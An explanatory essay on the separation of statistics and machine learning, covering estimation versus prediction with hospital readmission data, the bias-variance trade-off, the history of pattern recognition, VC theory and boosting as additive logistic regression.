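# Statistics and machine learning: how the two fields separated, and what statisticians would need in order to criticise and shape modern modelling

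## Estimating a parameter and predicting an outcome

Statistics and machine learning both fit mathematical models to data. Statistics, the older field, developed to work out what a sample shows about the population or process behind it, and its characteristic products are the clinical trial, the survey and the designed experiment. Machine learning became a separate community in the 1980s, mostly among computer scientists, physicists and engineers who wanted programs that could recognise speech or read handwriting. The two fields share much of their mathematics. In *Rise of the Machines*, Wasserman, a statistician who also teaches in a machine-learning department, defines both as the science of learning from data and attributes their differences to "history, conventions, emphasis and culture".

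Statisticians and machine learning researchers publish in different places and accept different evidence that a model is good. Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between estimating a parameter and predicting an outcome, which a single set of hospital records can illustrate.

### One set of hospital records, two jobs

Between 1999 and 2008, 130 American hospitals and hospital networks recorded 101,766 stays by patients with diabetes. The records, now public, list each patient's age, diagnoses, medications and length of stay, and whether the patient came back within 30 days.

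Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug keeps patients from coming back. The quantity of interest is the return rate if every patient took the drug, minus the rate if none did. Statisticians call the quantity an analysis is meant to learn an estimand. Nobody can observe it directly, so they estimate it from data and report how uncertain the estimate is. They usually do this with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Statisticians use "inference" to mean drawing conclusions about an estimand with a statement of uncertainty.

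*Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014), the best-known analysis of these records, estimated the difference in readmission associated with a blood test rather than a drug. The researchers suspected that patients whose doctors ordered an HbA1c test, a standard check on blood-sugar control, would return less often. They kept only each patient's first stay, because their method assumes independent observations, and dropped stays that ended in death or a hospice, which left 69,984 patients. Of those without the test, 9.4% came back within 30 days, against 8.7% of those with it. These rounded figures give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points for the gap, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the gap doesn't show that the test helped, because doctors chose whom to test, and the tested patients may have differed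 in other ways or had more attentive doctors. The researchers adjusted for age, diagnosis and several other characteristics, and still wrote that their analysis could not address cause and effect.

Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, used the same records to predict which patients would return, so that a hospital could follow them up. They kept all 101,766 stays, including repeat visits, and 11.16% of these led to a return within 30 days. (The rate is lower when each patient is counted once. In the reconstruction in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons* (2026), 9.0% of 69,973 patients returned.) Salim and Ibrahim scored their models by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to a randomly chosen patient who did not.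 Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best model reached 0.664.

Causes hardly matter for prediction. A patient's number of earlier hospital stays strongly predicts return in these data, though no doctor can change it. The blood test has a statistically solid association with return, but knowing that a patient had the test lowers the predicted risk only from 9.4% to 8.7%, which hardly helps in deciding whom to telephone.

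The Berkeley statistician Breiman (2001) named the two styles of work in *Statistical Modeling*, an essay that set off a long argument. A data model is a random process, with parameters to estimate, that is assumed to have produced the data. Strack and colleagues used a data model called logistic regression, in which a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics determines the odds of returning, and whether the patient returns is otherwise random. An algorithmic model is a procedure that turns inputs into predictions. It is judged only by its accuracy on new cases, without any claim about how the data arose. One example is the random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their predictions by vote.

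A model's formula alone does not show whether it is meant to estimate a parameter or predict an outcome. Salim and Ibrahim also ran a logistic regression, but as one of several models they compared, and they judged it by its AUC. Authors sometimes mix the two purposes. Strack and colleagues conclude that the decision to order the test is "a useful predictor of readmission rates", though they report no predictions for patients outside the data they used to fit the model.

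### Error on old cases and error on new ones

Judging predictions requires a loss, a rule that scores how bad each prediction was. For numbers, the common choice is squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. It also works for probabilities if a return counts as 1 and no return as 0. Salim and Ibrahim report an average squared error of 0.094, only slightly lower than the roughly 0.099 that would result from giving every patient the same 11.16% risk.

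The cases a modeller uses to fit a model form the training set, and the average loss on them is the training error. The average loss on separate cases, the test set, is the test error. Modellers usually want to know the generalisation error, which is the expected loss on new cases from the same source as the training set. Test error is an unbiased estimate of it as long as nobody used the test set to choose the model. Training error tends to be too low, because the fitting procedure has already adjusted the model to those cases.

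A model's performance on its training data can greatly overstate its performance on new data. *Predicting All-Cause Hospital Readmissions from Medical Claims Data of Hospitalised Patients* (Kadimisetty, Rajagopalan and SK, 2025) used a different dataset of 40,358 admissions from insurance claims, with a fifth set aside for testing. Its random forest had an AUC of 0.85 on the training set and 0.67 on the test set. The AUC for logistic regression fell from 0.716 to 0.663.

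*Prediction Goals and Prediction Errors*, a chapter of online course notes, gives the exact gap between training error and error on fresh outcomes for ordinary linear regression. If the true relationship is linear and a model with p coefficients is fitted to n cases whose outcomes have noise variance σ², the training error averages σ²(1 − p/n), while the error on fresh outcomes for the same cases averages σ²(1 + p/n). With 100 patients and 50 coefficients, the error on fresh outcomes is three times the training error. With 100 coefficients, the model fits the training outcomes perfectly, including their noise.

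A model overfits when it follows the accidents of the training set so closely that its error on new cases rises. A gap between training and test error can be a sign of overfitting, but it isn't the harm itself. In the claims data, the gap was much larger for the random forest than for logistic regression, yet the random forest still predicted slightly better on the test set. For decades both fields expected that adding parameters would eventually make predictions worse, but results from very large neural networks have since upset that expectation.

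### Why a biased estimate can win

Squared error has a property that explains a good part of the quarrel between the fields. Imagine collecting many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. For a new case with given inputs, the expected squared error of the prediction splits into three parts:

expected squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the prediction

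The noise is whatever the inputs do not determine, such as a patient's fall on the stairs a week after going home, and no model can remove it. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of models fitted to different training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction varies from one training set to the next. The proof takes a few lines. The error is the sum of the noise, the bias and the prediction's deviation from its average, and when this sum is squared, the cross terms average to zero because the noise in a new case is unrelated to the training set.

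The expected squared error of an estimate of a single number is also its squared bias plus its variance, but without the noise term. Suppose a drug lowers some measurement by 1 unit on average, individual responses vary around that with variance 4, and a small trial treats 4 patients. The average of the four responses has no bias and a variance of 4/4 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1. Halving that average centres the estimate on 0.5 instead of 1, which makes the squared bias 0.25. It also divides the variance by four, to 0.25. The expected squared error is then 0.5, half that of the unbiased estimate.

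One half is the best possible multiplier in this case. If μ is the true mean, v is the variance of the average and a is the multiplier, the error is (1 − a)²μ² + a²v, which is smallest when a = μ²/(μ² + v). Here μ and v are both 1, so a is one half.

Choosing the multiplier, however, required knowing the true mean. If the drug's real effect had been 3, halving would have raised the error from 1 to 2.5. Someone making predictions can instead try several multipliers on held-out patients and keep the one whose predictions best match the recorded outcomes. There is no comparable check on an estimate of a drug's effect, because the true effect is never recorded.

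The halved estimate also has defects that squared error does not measure. Across a hundred such trials, the unbiased averages would have a mean close to the true effect of 1, while the halved ones would have a mean close to 0.5, and adding more trials would not correct this. If the responses follow a bell curve, the usual 95% confidence interval, drawn around the halved estimate, would contain the true effect only about 83% of the time. These defects are serious for a regulator deciding whether a drug works, but may not matter at all to a hospital ranking patients by risk.

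Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) makes the same distinction for modelling in general. Researchers who want to explain concentrate on minimising bias, so that the model matches the theory under test. Those who want to predict minimise the sum of squared bias and variance, even if they lose some theoretical accuracy. Shmueli shows that a wrongly specified model can sometimes predict better than the correct one. So a field with a theory built around unbiased estimates can recommend different numbers for the same four patients than a field with a practice built around prediction, without either making an arithmetical mistake.

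### Neural networks, benchmarks and language models

A neural network is an algorithmic model made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the output to the next layer. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the curve turns a sum of −2.0 into about 0.12. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. A computer fits them by adjusting all the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on the training set.

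A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models on the same cases. The diabetes records are only a loose benchmark. *Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission in Patients With Diabetes Using Machine Learning* (Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah, 2025) compares four methods on them. The best, a method that adds up many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.667. Logistic regression followed at 0.642, and a deep neural network came last. It would be rash to rank the 0.667 above the 0.664 of Salim and Ibrahim, because the two papers divided the data differently.

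A large language model is a very large neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models.

### Which differences are only words

In the 1990s Rob Tibshirani, a Stanford statistician who worked in both fields, wrote a joking glossary of their equivalent terms. *Statistics vs. Machine Learning, fight!* (O'Connor, 2008) reproduces it. The glossary matches machine learning's "weights" with statistics' "parameters", "learning" with "fitting", and "supervised learning" with regression or classification. It also lists a large grant as a million dollars in machine learning and fifty thousand in statistics.

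Those first few pairs are synonyms, and the choice between them doesn't matter. Other words are used in both fields but with different meanings. UBC MDS, the data-science master's programme at the University of British Columbia, keeps a dictionary of these for its students. "Bias" in a neural network is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. A statistician would call it an intercept, and it has no connection with the bias in the decomposition above. A statistician's "sample of size 100" is a machine-learning researcher's "100 samples". Machine-learning engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, which involves no estimand.

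Tibshirani's glossary pairs machine learning's "generalization" with statistics' "test set performance". O'Connor was surprised to see a test set on the statistics side. In O'Connor's experience, statisticians judged a model by its assumptions and standard errors, while machine-learning people tested it on held-out data. A shared vocabulary would not remove this difference in evidence, or the difference between estimating a parameter and predicting an outcome. Wasserman adds that statisticians emphasize quantifying uncertainty, an emphasis he thinks machine learning perhaps lacks.

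The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks the glossary misses the larger point about deep learning. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak grants that the mathematics and code look almost the same as those for fitting a statistical model, but argues that the familiar words now describe a different process. In the textbook picture, mixing data from two sources makes fitting harder. Large networks, however, tend to improve as the mixture grows more varied, and people then use them for tasks they weren't trained on. Barak compares this training to a student practising a skill. Barak admits that this is an analogy rather than a theory, but it bears on how far statisticians' methods apply to deep learning.

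"The statistics community" is shorthand for people who trained in statistics departments and publish in statistics journals, and "the machine-learning community" for people, mostly from computer science, who publish at machine-learning conferences. Many people belong to both. When O'Connor was writing, Tibshirani, Jerome Friedman and Trevor Hastie taught a statistics course together at Stanford that covered nearly the same material as Andrew Ng's machine-learning course in computer science. The hospital papers show a similar overlap. Strack, the first author of the study that estimated an association and tested its significance, worked in a computer science department. Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah, who compared prediction methods, are in the statistics department at Wake Forest University.

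## How pattern recognition grew up outside statistics, 1936 to 2000

Sorting cases into classes, later a central task of machine learning, began as a problem in statistics. In 1936 Ronald Fisher, the English statistician who developed much of the theory of estimation and experimental design, published a paper on telling species of iris apart. He had four measurements, the length and width of the sepals and of the petals, for 50 flowers from each of three species. To separate two species, he looked for the weighted sum of the measurements with the largest gap between the species' averages relative to the spread within each species.

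The best weights are proportional to S⁻¹g, where g is the list of gaps between the two species' average measurements and S is the table of variances and covariances within a species. This formula can give weight to a measurement that looks useless on its own. Suppose two species differ by 1 unit in average petal length and not at all in average sepal length. Within each species, both measurements have variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.8. Petal length alone puts the averages 1 standard deviation apart. Fisher's weights for petal and sepal length are in the ratio 1 to −0.8, and the resulting score puts the averages 1.67 standard deviations apart. Sepal length reflects the flower's overall size, so subtracting part of it removes variation in petal length that is unrelated to species.

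The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) dates the next step to 1939, when the mathematician Abraham Wald stated classification as a problem of optimal decision. Wald's approach calculates the best rule from the probability of each class, the probability of each observation within each class, and a loss for each kind of mistake. If all mistakes have the same loss, the best rule assigns each case to the class that is most probable given the observation.

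Hardt and Recht illustrate the rule with abalone, sea snails whose sex they predict from the number of rings on the shell. The best rule predicts male for snails with up to 8 rings and female for those with 9 or more, because those are the more likely sexes at those counts. It is wrong very often because the ring counts of the two sexes overlap heavily, but no other rule based on the rings alone does better.

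Wald's calculation assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. The engineers who took up classification in the 1950s mostly didn't.

### Machines that read

C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation, a maker of business machines, on reading the characters that banks print on cheques in magnetic ink. A magnetic head turns each character into an electrical signal, which the machine samples as a list of voltages. Smudged ink and noise in the device distort these voltages. Chow's 1957 paper treated recognition as a statistical choice among hypotheses, one for each character, and cited Wald's book on decision functions. The paper appeared in an engineering journal, and Agrawala (1977) later reprinted it in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* with other early work in the field.

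Chow also let the machine refuse to answer, an option Fisher's botanist did not need. The machine computes the probability of each character given the voltages. It names the most probable one if that probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the character. Suppose a smudged digit is a four with probability 0.70 and a nine with probability 0.25. With a threshold of 0.6 the machine reads a four, and with a threshold of 0.9 it passes the cheque to a clerk. Chow proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. A more general version gives each kind of mistake its own weight, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

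The circuit implemented a data model, which had to specify how ink and electronics distort each character. Chow conceded that a realistic estimate of this noise is usually hard to get.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges, had already found a way round that difficulty. In reports of 1951 and 1952 for the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine, they classified a new case by looking at the known cases most similar to it, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. Agrawala reprinted the reports 25 years later, partly because they had become hard to find. By then engineers had taken over the method, now known as nearest-neighbour classification. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, copying the class of the single nearest case gives at most twice the smallest possible error rate. Their paper came out in an engineering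 journal on information theory.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, came to pattern recognition from the study of the brain. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), his report of January 1957 proposed a brain model called the perceptron, based on what he called a theory of statistical separability. The machine had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid. It took a weighted sum of their readings and put the image in one class if the sum was positive and in the other if it was negative. After a mistake, it added the readings to the weights or subtracted them, which moved the sum for that image toward the correct sign.

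Correcting the weights for one image can make the machine misclassify another, but a theorem from the 1960s shows that the corrections eventually stop if some set of weights classifies every training image correctly. In the version that Hardt and Recht prove, the machine also makes a correction when the sum has the right sign but a size below 1. Treat each image as a list of numbers, let D be the length of the longest list, and let γ be the distance from the best possible boundary to the nearest image. Each correction adds at most 2 + D² to the squared length of the weight list, so after m corrections its length is at most √(m(2 + D²)). Each correction also moves the weights by at least γ in the direction of the best solution, so the length is at least mγ. Together, these bounds imply that m is at most (2 + D²)/γ². With D = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 300 corrections, however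 many sensors it has.

This argument involves no probability, noise model or estimand. A second theorem from the same decade did require a weak assumption about the data, that new images come from the same source as the training images. Under that assumption, a perceptron that fits its training images will also tend to classify new ones correctly.

### Highleyman's punch cards

Engineers with competing machines needed a way to compare them. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and collected the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each of 50 writers. They stored the 1,800 characters on punch cards, each as a 12 by 12 grid of black or white squares. They used this data to check a method by Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs and could not reproduce the published results. Bledsoe asked for the data and ran the test again. He fitted the method to the characters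 from 40 writers and tested it on those from the other 10, where its error rate was about 60%. Hardt and Recht think this may be the first use of separate training and test sets.

Highleyman also sent the cards to Chow, and then offered copies to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies went out. Using Bledsoe's division of the writers, Chow reduced the error to 41.7%. In the late 1960s John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute reduced it to 31.7% with a refinement of the perceptron, using 84 features that described edges in the image. Human readers got 15.7% of the characters wrong, so the data were poor.

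Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) asked how accurate the usual estimate of a machine's error rate, the share of test characters it got wrong, was and how it improved with more data. Highleyman gave confidence intervals for the estimate and calculated them for other people's published results. Chow's result shows why the intervals were needed. The 41.7% error rate came from 150 mistakes on 360 test characters, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 47%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the characters came from only ten writers and each writer's characters resemble one another.

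Highleyman also tried to work out how to divide a fixed sample between training and testing, and concluded that the test share should never be smaller than the training share. Bledsoe's division, with four times as many writers for training as for testing, breaks that rule, as do most later ones. Laveen Kanal, whose 1974 survey of the field opens Agrawala's volume, reported that Highleyman's analysis rested on "shaky assumptions". By 1968 researchers preferred to leave out one case at a time, fit the model to all the others, test it on the missing case and average the results. This uses nearly all the data for fitting, but a sample of 1,000 cases requires 1,000 fits.

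The engineers also learned for themselves how overfitting works. Kanal described experiments in which accuracy on new cases rose and then fell as designers added measurements, while the error on the training set kept shrinking. A 1972 analysis of two classes with bell-shaped distributions suggested at least three training cases per class for every measurement. Highleyman's cards gave 40 training examples of each character for 144 squares, a ratio of less than 0.3.

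By 1973 the subject had a standard textbook, *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis* by Duda and Hart. Hardt and Recht, who model their own first chapters on it, find its contents strikingly similar to the core of machine learning today. Duda and Hart warned against testing on the training data, and against the subtler mistake of "training on the testing data", in which a designer repeatedly refines a machine in response to its score on the same test set. Barak, writing on the blog Windows on Theory, thinks deep-learning practitioners would recognise passages from both Highleyman's paper and this book.

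### Tukey's call and the road statistics took

John Tukey, who divided his time between Princeton and Bell Labs, published "The Future of Data Analysis" in the same year as Highleyman's paper. Tukey wanted statisticians to take up real problems even when they resisted mathematical treatment. *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019) opens with a passage in which he described the alternative as "the smooth road of unreal assumptions, arbitrary criteria, and abstract results". On this view, the problems of learning from data define the field, and mathematics is one of several tools for solving them.

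Academic statistics mostly moved towards mathematical theory instead. In a 1997 lecture, the Stanford statistician Jerome Friedman listed the subjects taught in graduate statistics programmes, which ranged from probability and measure theory to asymptotics and martingales but did not include computing. He thought statistics had come to mean the set of problems that these tools could solve.

Highleyman's cards show why reading machines fell outside that set. A grid of 144 black or white squares can form 2¹⁴⁴ different images, and nobody had a believable probability distribution over them. A statistician could assume that the images of each letter follow a normal distribution in 144 dimensions, but would then have to estimate a 144 by 144 covariance matrix for each letter. Forty examples of a letter are too few, because the estimated matrix would have no inverse and the formulas require one.

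The problem also had no estimand. A crop trial estimates the effect of a fertiliser, which is a fact about the world. Nobody wanted to know the correct weight for the square in the top left corner of a letter, and a different set of weights that worked just as well would have been equally acceptable. The work produced a machine and an error count, and a department that judged research by its theorems would have had trouble evaluating either.

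The separation was never complete. Kanal listed *Biometrika* and the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* among the statistical journals that frequently carried papers relevant to pattern classification. But Kanal also counted more than 500 articles on pattern recognition in the English-language engineering literature since 1968. Tukey and Friedman's 1974 paper on a method for finding revealing two-dimensional views of complicated data appeared in a computing journal of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body.

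The engineers meanwhile built their own institutions. Nagy (2010), in *Document Systems Analysis*, dates their first pattern recognition meeting to October 1966. An international conference followed in 1973, an international association in 1978 and a new IEEE journal in 1979. A researcher could now spend a whole career building classifiers without belonging to a statistics department.

### A guarantee without a data model

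The engineers still lacked a theory that suited their practice. Wald's theory required known probabilities, but a designer had only a training set and a collection of possible rules. In Moscow in the late 1960s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis asked what they could prove under those conditions. They assumed that the training cases were drawn independently from some source and that new cases would come from the same source, but they assumed nothing about the source itself.

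For a single rule, chosen before anyone looks at the data, the question is easy. Each training case is either an error or not, so the training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones whose expected value is the true error. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far such an average can stray:

probability that training error and true error differ by more than ε ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

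But a designer picks the rule after seeing the data, usually the one with the lowest training error, and the inequality does not apply to a rule chosen this way. If 1,000 people answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping a fair coin, the luckiest of them will probably get around 66 right, even though their true accuracy is 50%.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore asked for a guarantee that covers every rule in the collection at once. Then it doesn't matter how the designer chooses. When there are M rules, the probability that at least one of them has a gap larger than ε is at most the sum of the M separate probabilities, which is 2M·exp(−2nε²). Call the acceptable risk of failure d, set 2M·exp(−2nε²) equal to d and solve for ε:

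ε = √( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )

So with probability at least 1 − d, the training error of every rule lies within ε of its true error. For M = 1,000 rules, n = 10,000 cases and d = 0.05, the ratio 2M/d is 40,000 and its natural logarithm is about 10.6. Dividing by 2n = 20,000 and taking the square root gives ε ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points.

The margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as rules are added. It would be 1.4 points for one rule fixed in advance and 3.0 points for a million rules. The rule with the lowest training error has a true error at most 2ε, here 4.6 points, above that of the best rule in the collection. This is because its true error is at most ε above its training error, its training error is no higher than the best rule's, and the best rule's training error is at most ε above that rule's true error.

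The perceptron has infinitely many possible weights, so M is infinite and the formula is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the number of rules with a measure of how flexible the collection of rules is, now called the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For weighted sums of k inputs with the cut-off at zero, the VC dimension is k.

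In the form that Hardt and Recht give, the gap is then at most √((V·ln n + ln(1/d))/n), where V is the VC dimension. For a rule that separates two classes with 144 weights, and a training set of 1,440 characters like Bledsoe's, the bound is about 85 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. With a million characters it falls to about 4.5 points. The bound has to hold for the worst possible source of data, and the gap is usually smaller for real sources. The bound is also uninformative once a model has more parameters than training cases, at least for the many kinds of model whose VC dimension grows with the number of parameters.

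Vapnik later showed that the parameter count need not be the right measure. If all the data lie within distance D of the origin and the rule must separate the classes by a margin γ, the relevant dimension is about D²/γ², however many inputs there are. Nearly the same ratio limits the number of mistakes the perceptron makes. In the 1990s Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs built this idea into the support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. For some years support vector machines competed with neural networks for the best results on handwritten digits.

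Vapnik's theory is statistics by any reasonable definition. It concerns random samples and uses a statistician's inequality, and probabilists extended it from the 1970s on. But it does not describe the source of the data or estimate any quantity in it, as a data model does. In the 1980s, computer scientists in the United States built a related theory that also took account of how long a program needs to find a good rule. Hosking, Pednault and Sudan, all at IBM, wrote in *A statistical perspective on data mining* that classical statistics, Vapnik's theory and this computational theory had developed "largely independently". They advised statisticians and data miners to study each other's methods.

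### Artificial intelligence turns to data

Artificial intelligence was a separate field from pattern recognition for most of this period. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who set its direction, wanted programs that reasoned with symbols and logic, and they turned away from fitting numbers to patterns. Their approach led to expert systems, which apply rules written by hand. These systems succeeded in industry but adapted poorly to new information, because people had to rewrite the rules.

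A group of AI researchers who wanted programs to improve with experience held the first International Workshop on Machine Learning in 1981. The early papers still dealt mainly with logic, and Hardt and Recht remark that they seem to come from a different field from today's machine learning. The group's own journal, *Machine Learning*, began in 1986. A year later the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, long known as NIPS, met in Denver and brought together engineers, physicists and neuroscientists who worked on neural networks.

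Two methods drew people in. One was backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how a small change in each weight of a many-layered neural network would affect the network's error. Researchers had found it before, but work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986 made it widely known. Researchers could use it to train networks with layers between input and output, which Rosenblatt's correction rule could not train.

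The other was the decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of simple questions. For the hospital records, the first question might be whether a patient had any earlier stays, with a different second question for each group. The computer searches for the questions that best separate the classes. Ross Quinlan described how to grow such trees in the first volume of *Machine Learning*. Two years earlier, Breiman, Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone had published *Classification and Regression Trees*, known as CART, which reached much the same method from the statistical side. CART put more weight on cutting trees back to avoid overfitting.

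Shared data led the new community to rely even more on measured performance. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to compare nearest-neighbour methods with Quinlan's trees, and in 1987 he put a public collection of datasets online. Fisher's iris data became its most popular dataset. The American military research agency DARPA was then starting to judge speech recognition by scores on common test data, which influenced the kind of work the field rewarded. By the end of the decade, machine learning resembled the pattern recognition of the 1960s much more than the logic-based work of its own first workshop.

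### Statisticians who joined in

Some statisticians read this work closely, as did Halbert White, an econometrician at the University of California, San Diego. In papers of 1989, White showed that backpropagation, when it updates the weights after each case, is a form of stochastic approximation, a method the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro had introduced in 1951. He also showed that when no network of a given size is exactly right, the weights converge, under suitable conditions, to those of the best approximation available at that size, with errors that follow a bell curve in large samples. This makes it possible to test, for instance, whether a given input contributes anything.

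Bing Cheng and Michael Titterington reviewed neural networks for readers of *Statistical Science* in 1994 and found familiar methods under new names. A single unit with an S-shaped curve computes the same function as logistic regression. A network with one middle layer adds up several such curves, each applied to its own weighted sum of the inputs. This makes it a close relative of projection pursuit regression, which Friedman and Werner Stuetzle published in 1981. Brian Ripley of Oxford went furthest in his book *Pattern Recognition and Neural Networks* (1996), which puts networks, trees, nearest neighbours and Fisher's discriminant in one framework and treats choosing a network's size as ordinary model selection.

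In 1992, Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat used the trade-off between bias and variance to argue that the neural networks of the day were inadequate for hard problems of perception.

The largest attempt at a fair comparison was StatLog, a European project of the early 1990s. Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI in Britain, edited its 1994 report, *Machine Learning, Neural and Statistical Classification*, with the statisticians David Spiegelhalter and Charles Taylor. In a 1995 summary, Ross King, Cao Feng and Alistair Sutherland described results for seventeen methods on twelve large datasets from image analysis, medicine, engineering and finance. Which method performed best depended heavily on the data. Trees and similar methods tended to do well on data with very skewed measurements and many yes-or-no attributes.

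The result should have discouraged claims of general superiority from either side. The project's categories also fitted the methods badly, since the summary lists CART, which four statisticians developed, under symbolic learning rather than statistics. Twelve datasets are few for drawing rules about which method suits which data, so the advice about skewed measurements is best read as a suggestion.

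### Friedman in Houston

Friedman gave the 1997 lecture on data mining, the search for useful patterns in large databases, at a yearly symposium in Houston on the interface between computing and statistics. Software companies were then promoting data mining heavily, and Friedman (1997), in *Data Mining and Statistics*, compared the trade to a gold rush in which the largest profits come from selling tools to the miners. Nearly every package offered decision trees, nearest neighbours and clustering, and some offered neural networks, but almost none offered hypothesis tests, experimental design or even linear and logistic regression. Friedman concluded that the methods in use came from outside statistics and that the core methods of statistics had "largely been ignored".

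Friedman's complaint was a little hard on statistics. His own list of what the packages contained includes CART and CHAID, another tree method that a statistician had published. Nearest-neighbour methods go back to the statisticians Fix and Hodges. Friedman was complaining about what the profession had embraced, and he acknowledged that neural networks, pattern recognition and machine learning had important beginnings in statistics, though most statisticians then neglected them.

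Friedman saw two ways forward for statistics. It could concentrate on what it did best, inference based on probability and mathematics. Friedman called this "highly defensible" and thought it might even prove the best strategy, but the field would then have to accept a shrinking role in the growing business of data. Or it could follow Tukey and define itself by the problems it studies. Statisticians would then have to make computing a basic research tool, teach subjects such as optimisation and database management, and accept that tests on data can validate a method as well as theorems can. Friedman argued that many of the rival fields would never have needed to exist if statistics had included computing from the start.

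As evidence that little had changed, Friedman quoted a review from that year of a paper submitted to the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. The reviewer was "somewhat troubled by the absence of theoretical evidence" and asked for results on how the method behaves as samples grow without limit. One review is weak evidence about a whole profession, and the lecture gives no figures for Friedman's other worry, a "brain drain" of students and researchers to neighbouring fields. Friedman was a well-placed insider and presented these views as opinion.

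Friedman also criticised the data miners for showing no real concern for how well their methods performed, and for seeming to think that an analysis with less than a gigabyte of data could not be worthwhile. Friedman pointed out that a good method on a random sample can beat a crude method on the whole database.

By then there were signs of contact between the fields. The statisticians David Madigan and Daryl Pregibon co-wrote *Statistical Themes and Lessons for Data Mining* (Glymour, Madigan and colleagues, 1997), which appeared in the first volume of the data miners' new journal. Arnold Goodman, who had founded the symposium at which Friedman spoke, recalled in *Statistics Is the Road from Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery* (2001) that in 1997 he had hoped the two fields would learn from each other. In 2019, He and colleagues wrote that the distinctions between machine learning and statistics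 had begun to fall away by the 1990s. That description fits the methods better than the departments, journals and careers that Friedman was talking about.

### Boosting turns out to be logistic regression

Friedman's next project showed what a statistician could add to boosting, a method developed outside statistics. Boosting came from the computational theory of learning, where researchers asked whether a program could combine rules that are only slightly better than guessing into one that is very accurate. Robert Schapire proved that it could, and in the mid-1990s he and Yoav Freund turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost.

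AdaBoost starts by giving all training cases equal weight and fits a simple classifier, often a very small decision tree. It then raises the weight of the cases that the classifier got wrong, lowers the weight of the others and fits the next classifier to the reweighted data. After many rounds the classifiers vote. A classifier with weighted error rate e gets a vote of ½·ln((1 − e)/e), so more accurate classifiers count for more. To statisticians the procedure looked unlike any method they knew, and it worked very well. Its accuracy on new cases often kept improving as rounds were added, long after bounds based on VC dimension would have predicted overfitting.

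In "Additive Logistic Regression" (*Annals of Statistics*, 2000), Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Rob Tibshirani explained where AdaBoost's odd-looking steps come from. They coded the outcome y as +1 or −1 and let F be the weighted total of the votes, so that the sign of F is the prediction. They showed that AdaBoost adds one classifier at a time to reduce the average of exp(−yF). This loss is small when F has the right sign and is far from zero, and it grows fast as F moves away from zero with the wrong sign.

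Now consider all cases with the same inputs, and let p be the share of them with outcome +1. Their average loss is

p·exp(−F) + (1 − p)·exp(F)

To find the best F, set the derivative to zero. This gives (1 − p)·exp(F) = p·exp(−F), so exp(2F) = p/(1 − p), and therefore

F = ½·ln( p/(1 − p) )

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome, so the ideal F is half the log-odds. If 80% of such patients return to hospital, the odds are 4 and F is 0.69. Logistic regression also models the log-odds, but it uses one weighted sum where boosting uses many small trees. The formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−2F)) turns F back into a probability.

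The same calculation explains the votes. Suppose the current total is F and the next classifier f, which answers +1 or −1, enters with vote c. Each case's loss becomes exp(−yF)·exp(−c·y·f). The first factor is fixed and is the weight that AdaBoost gives the case. If the weights add up to 1 and f is wrong on a weighted share e, the new loss is (1 − e)·exp(−c) + e·exp(c). This is the expression above with 1 − e in place of p, so the best c is ½·ln((1 − e)/e), the vote that Freund and Schapire had prescribed. With e = 0.3, the vote is 0.42, and AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the cases that f got wrong by 1.53 and the other weights by 0.65.

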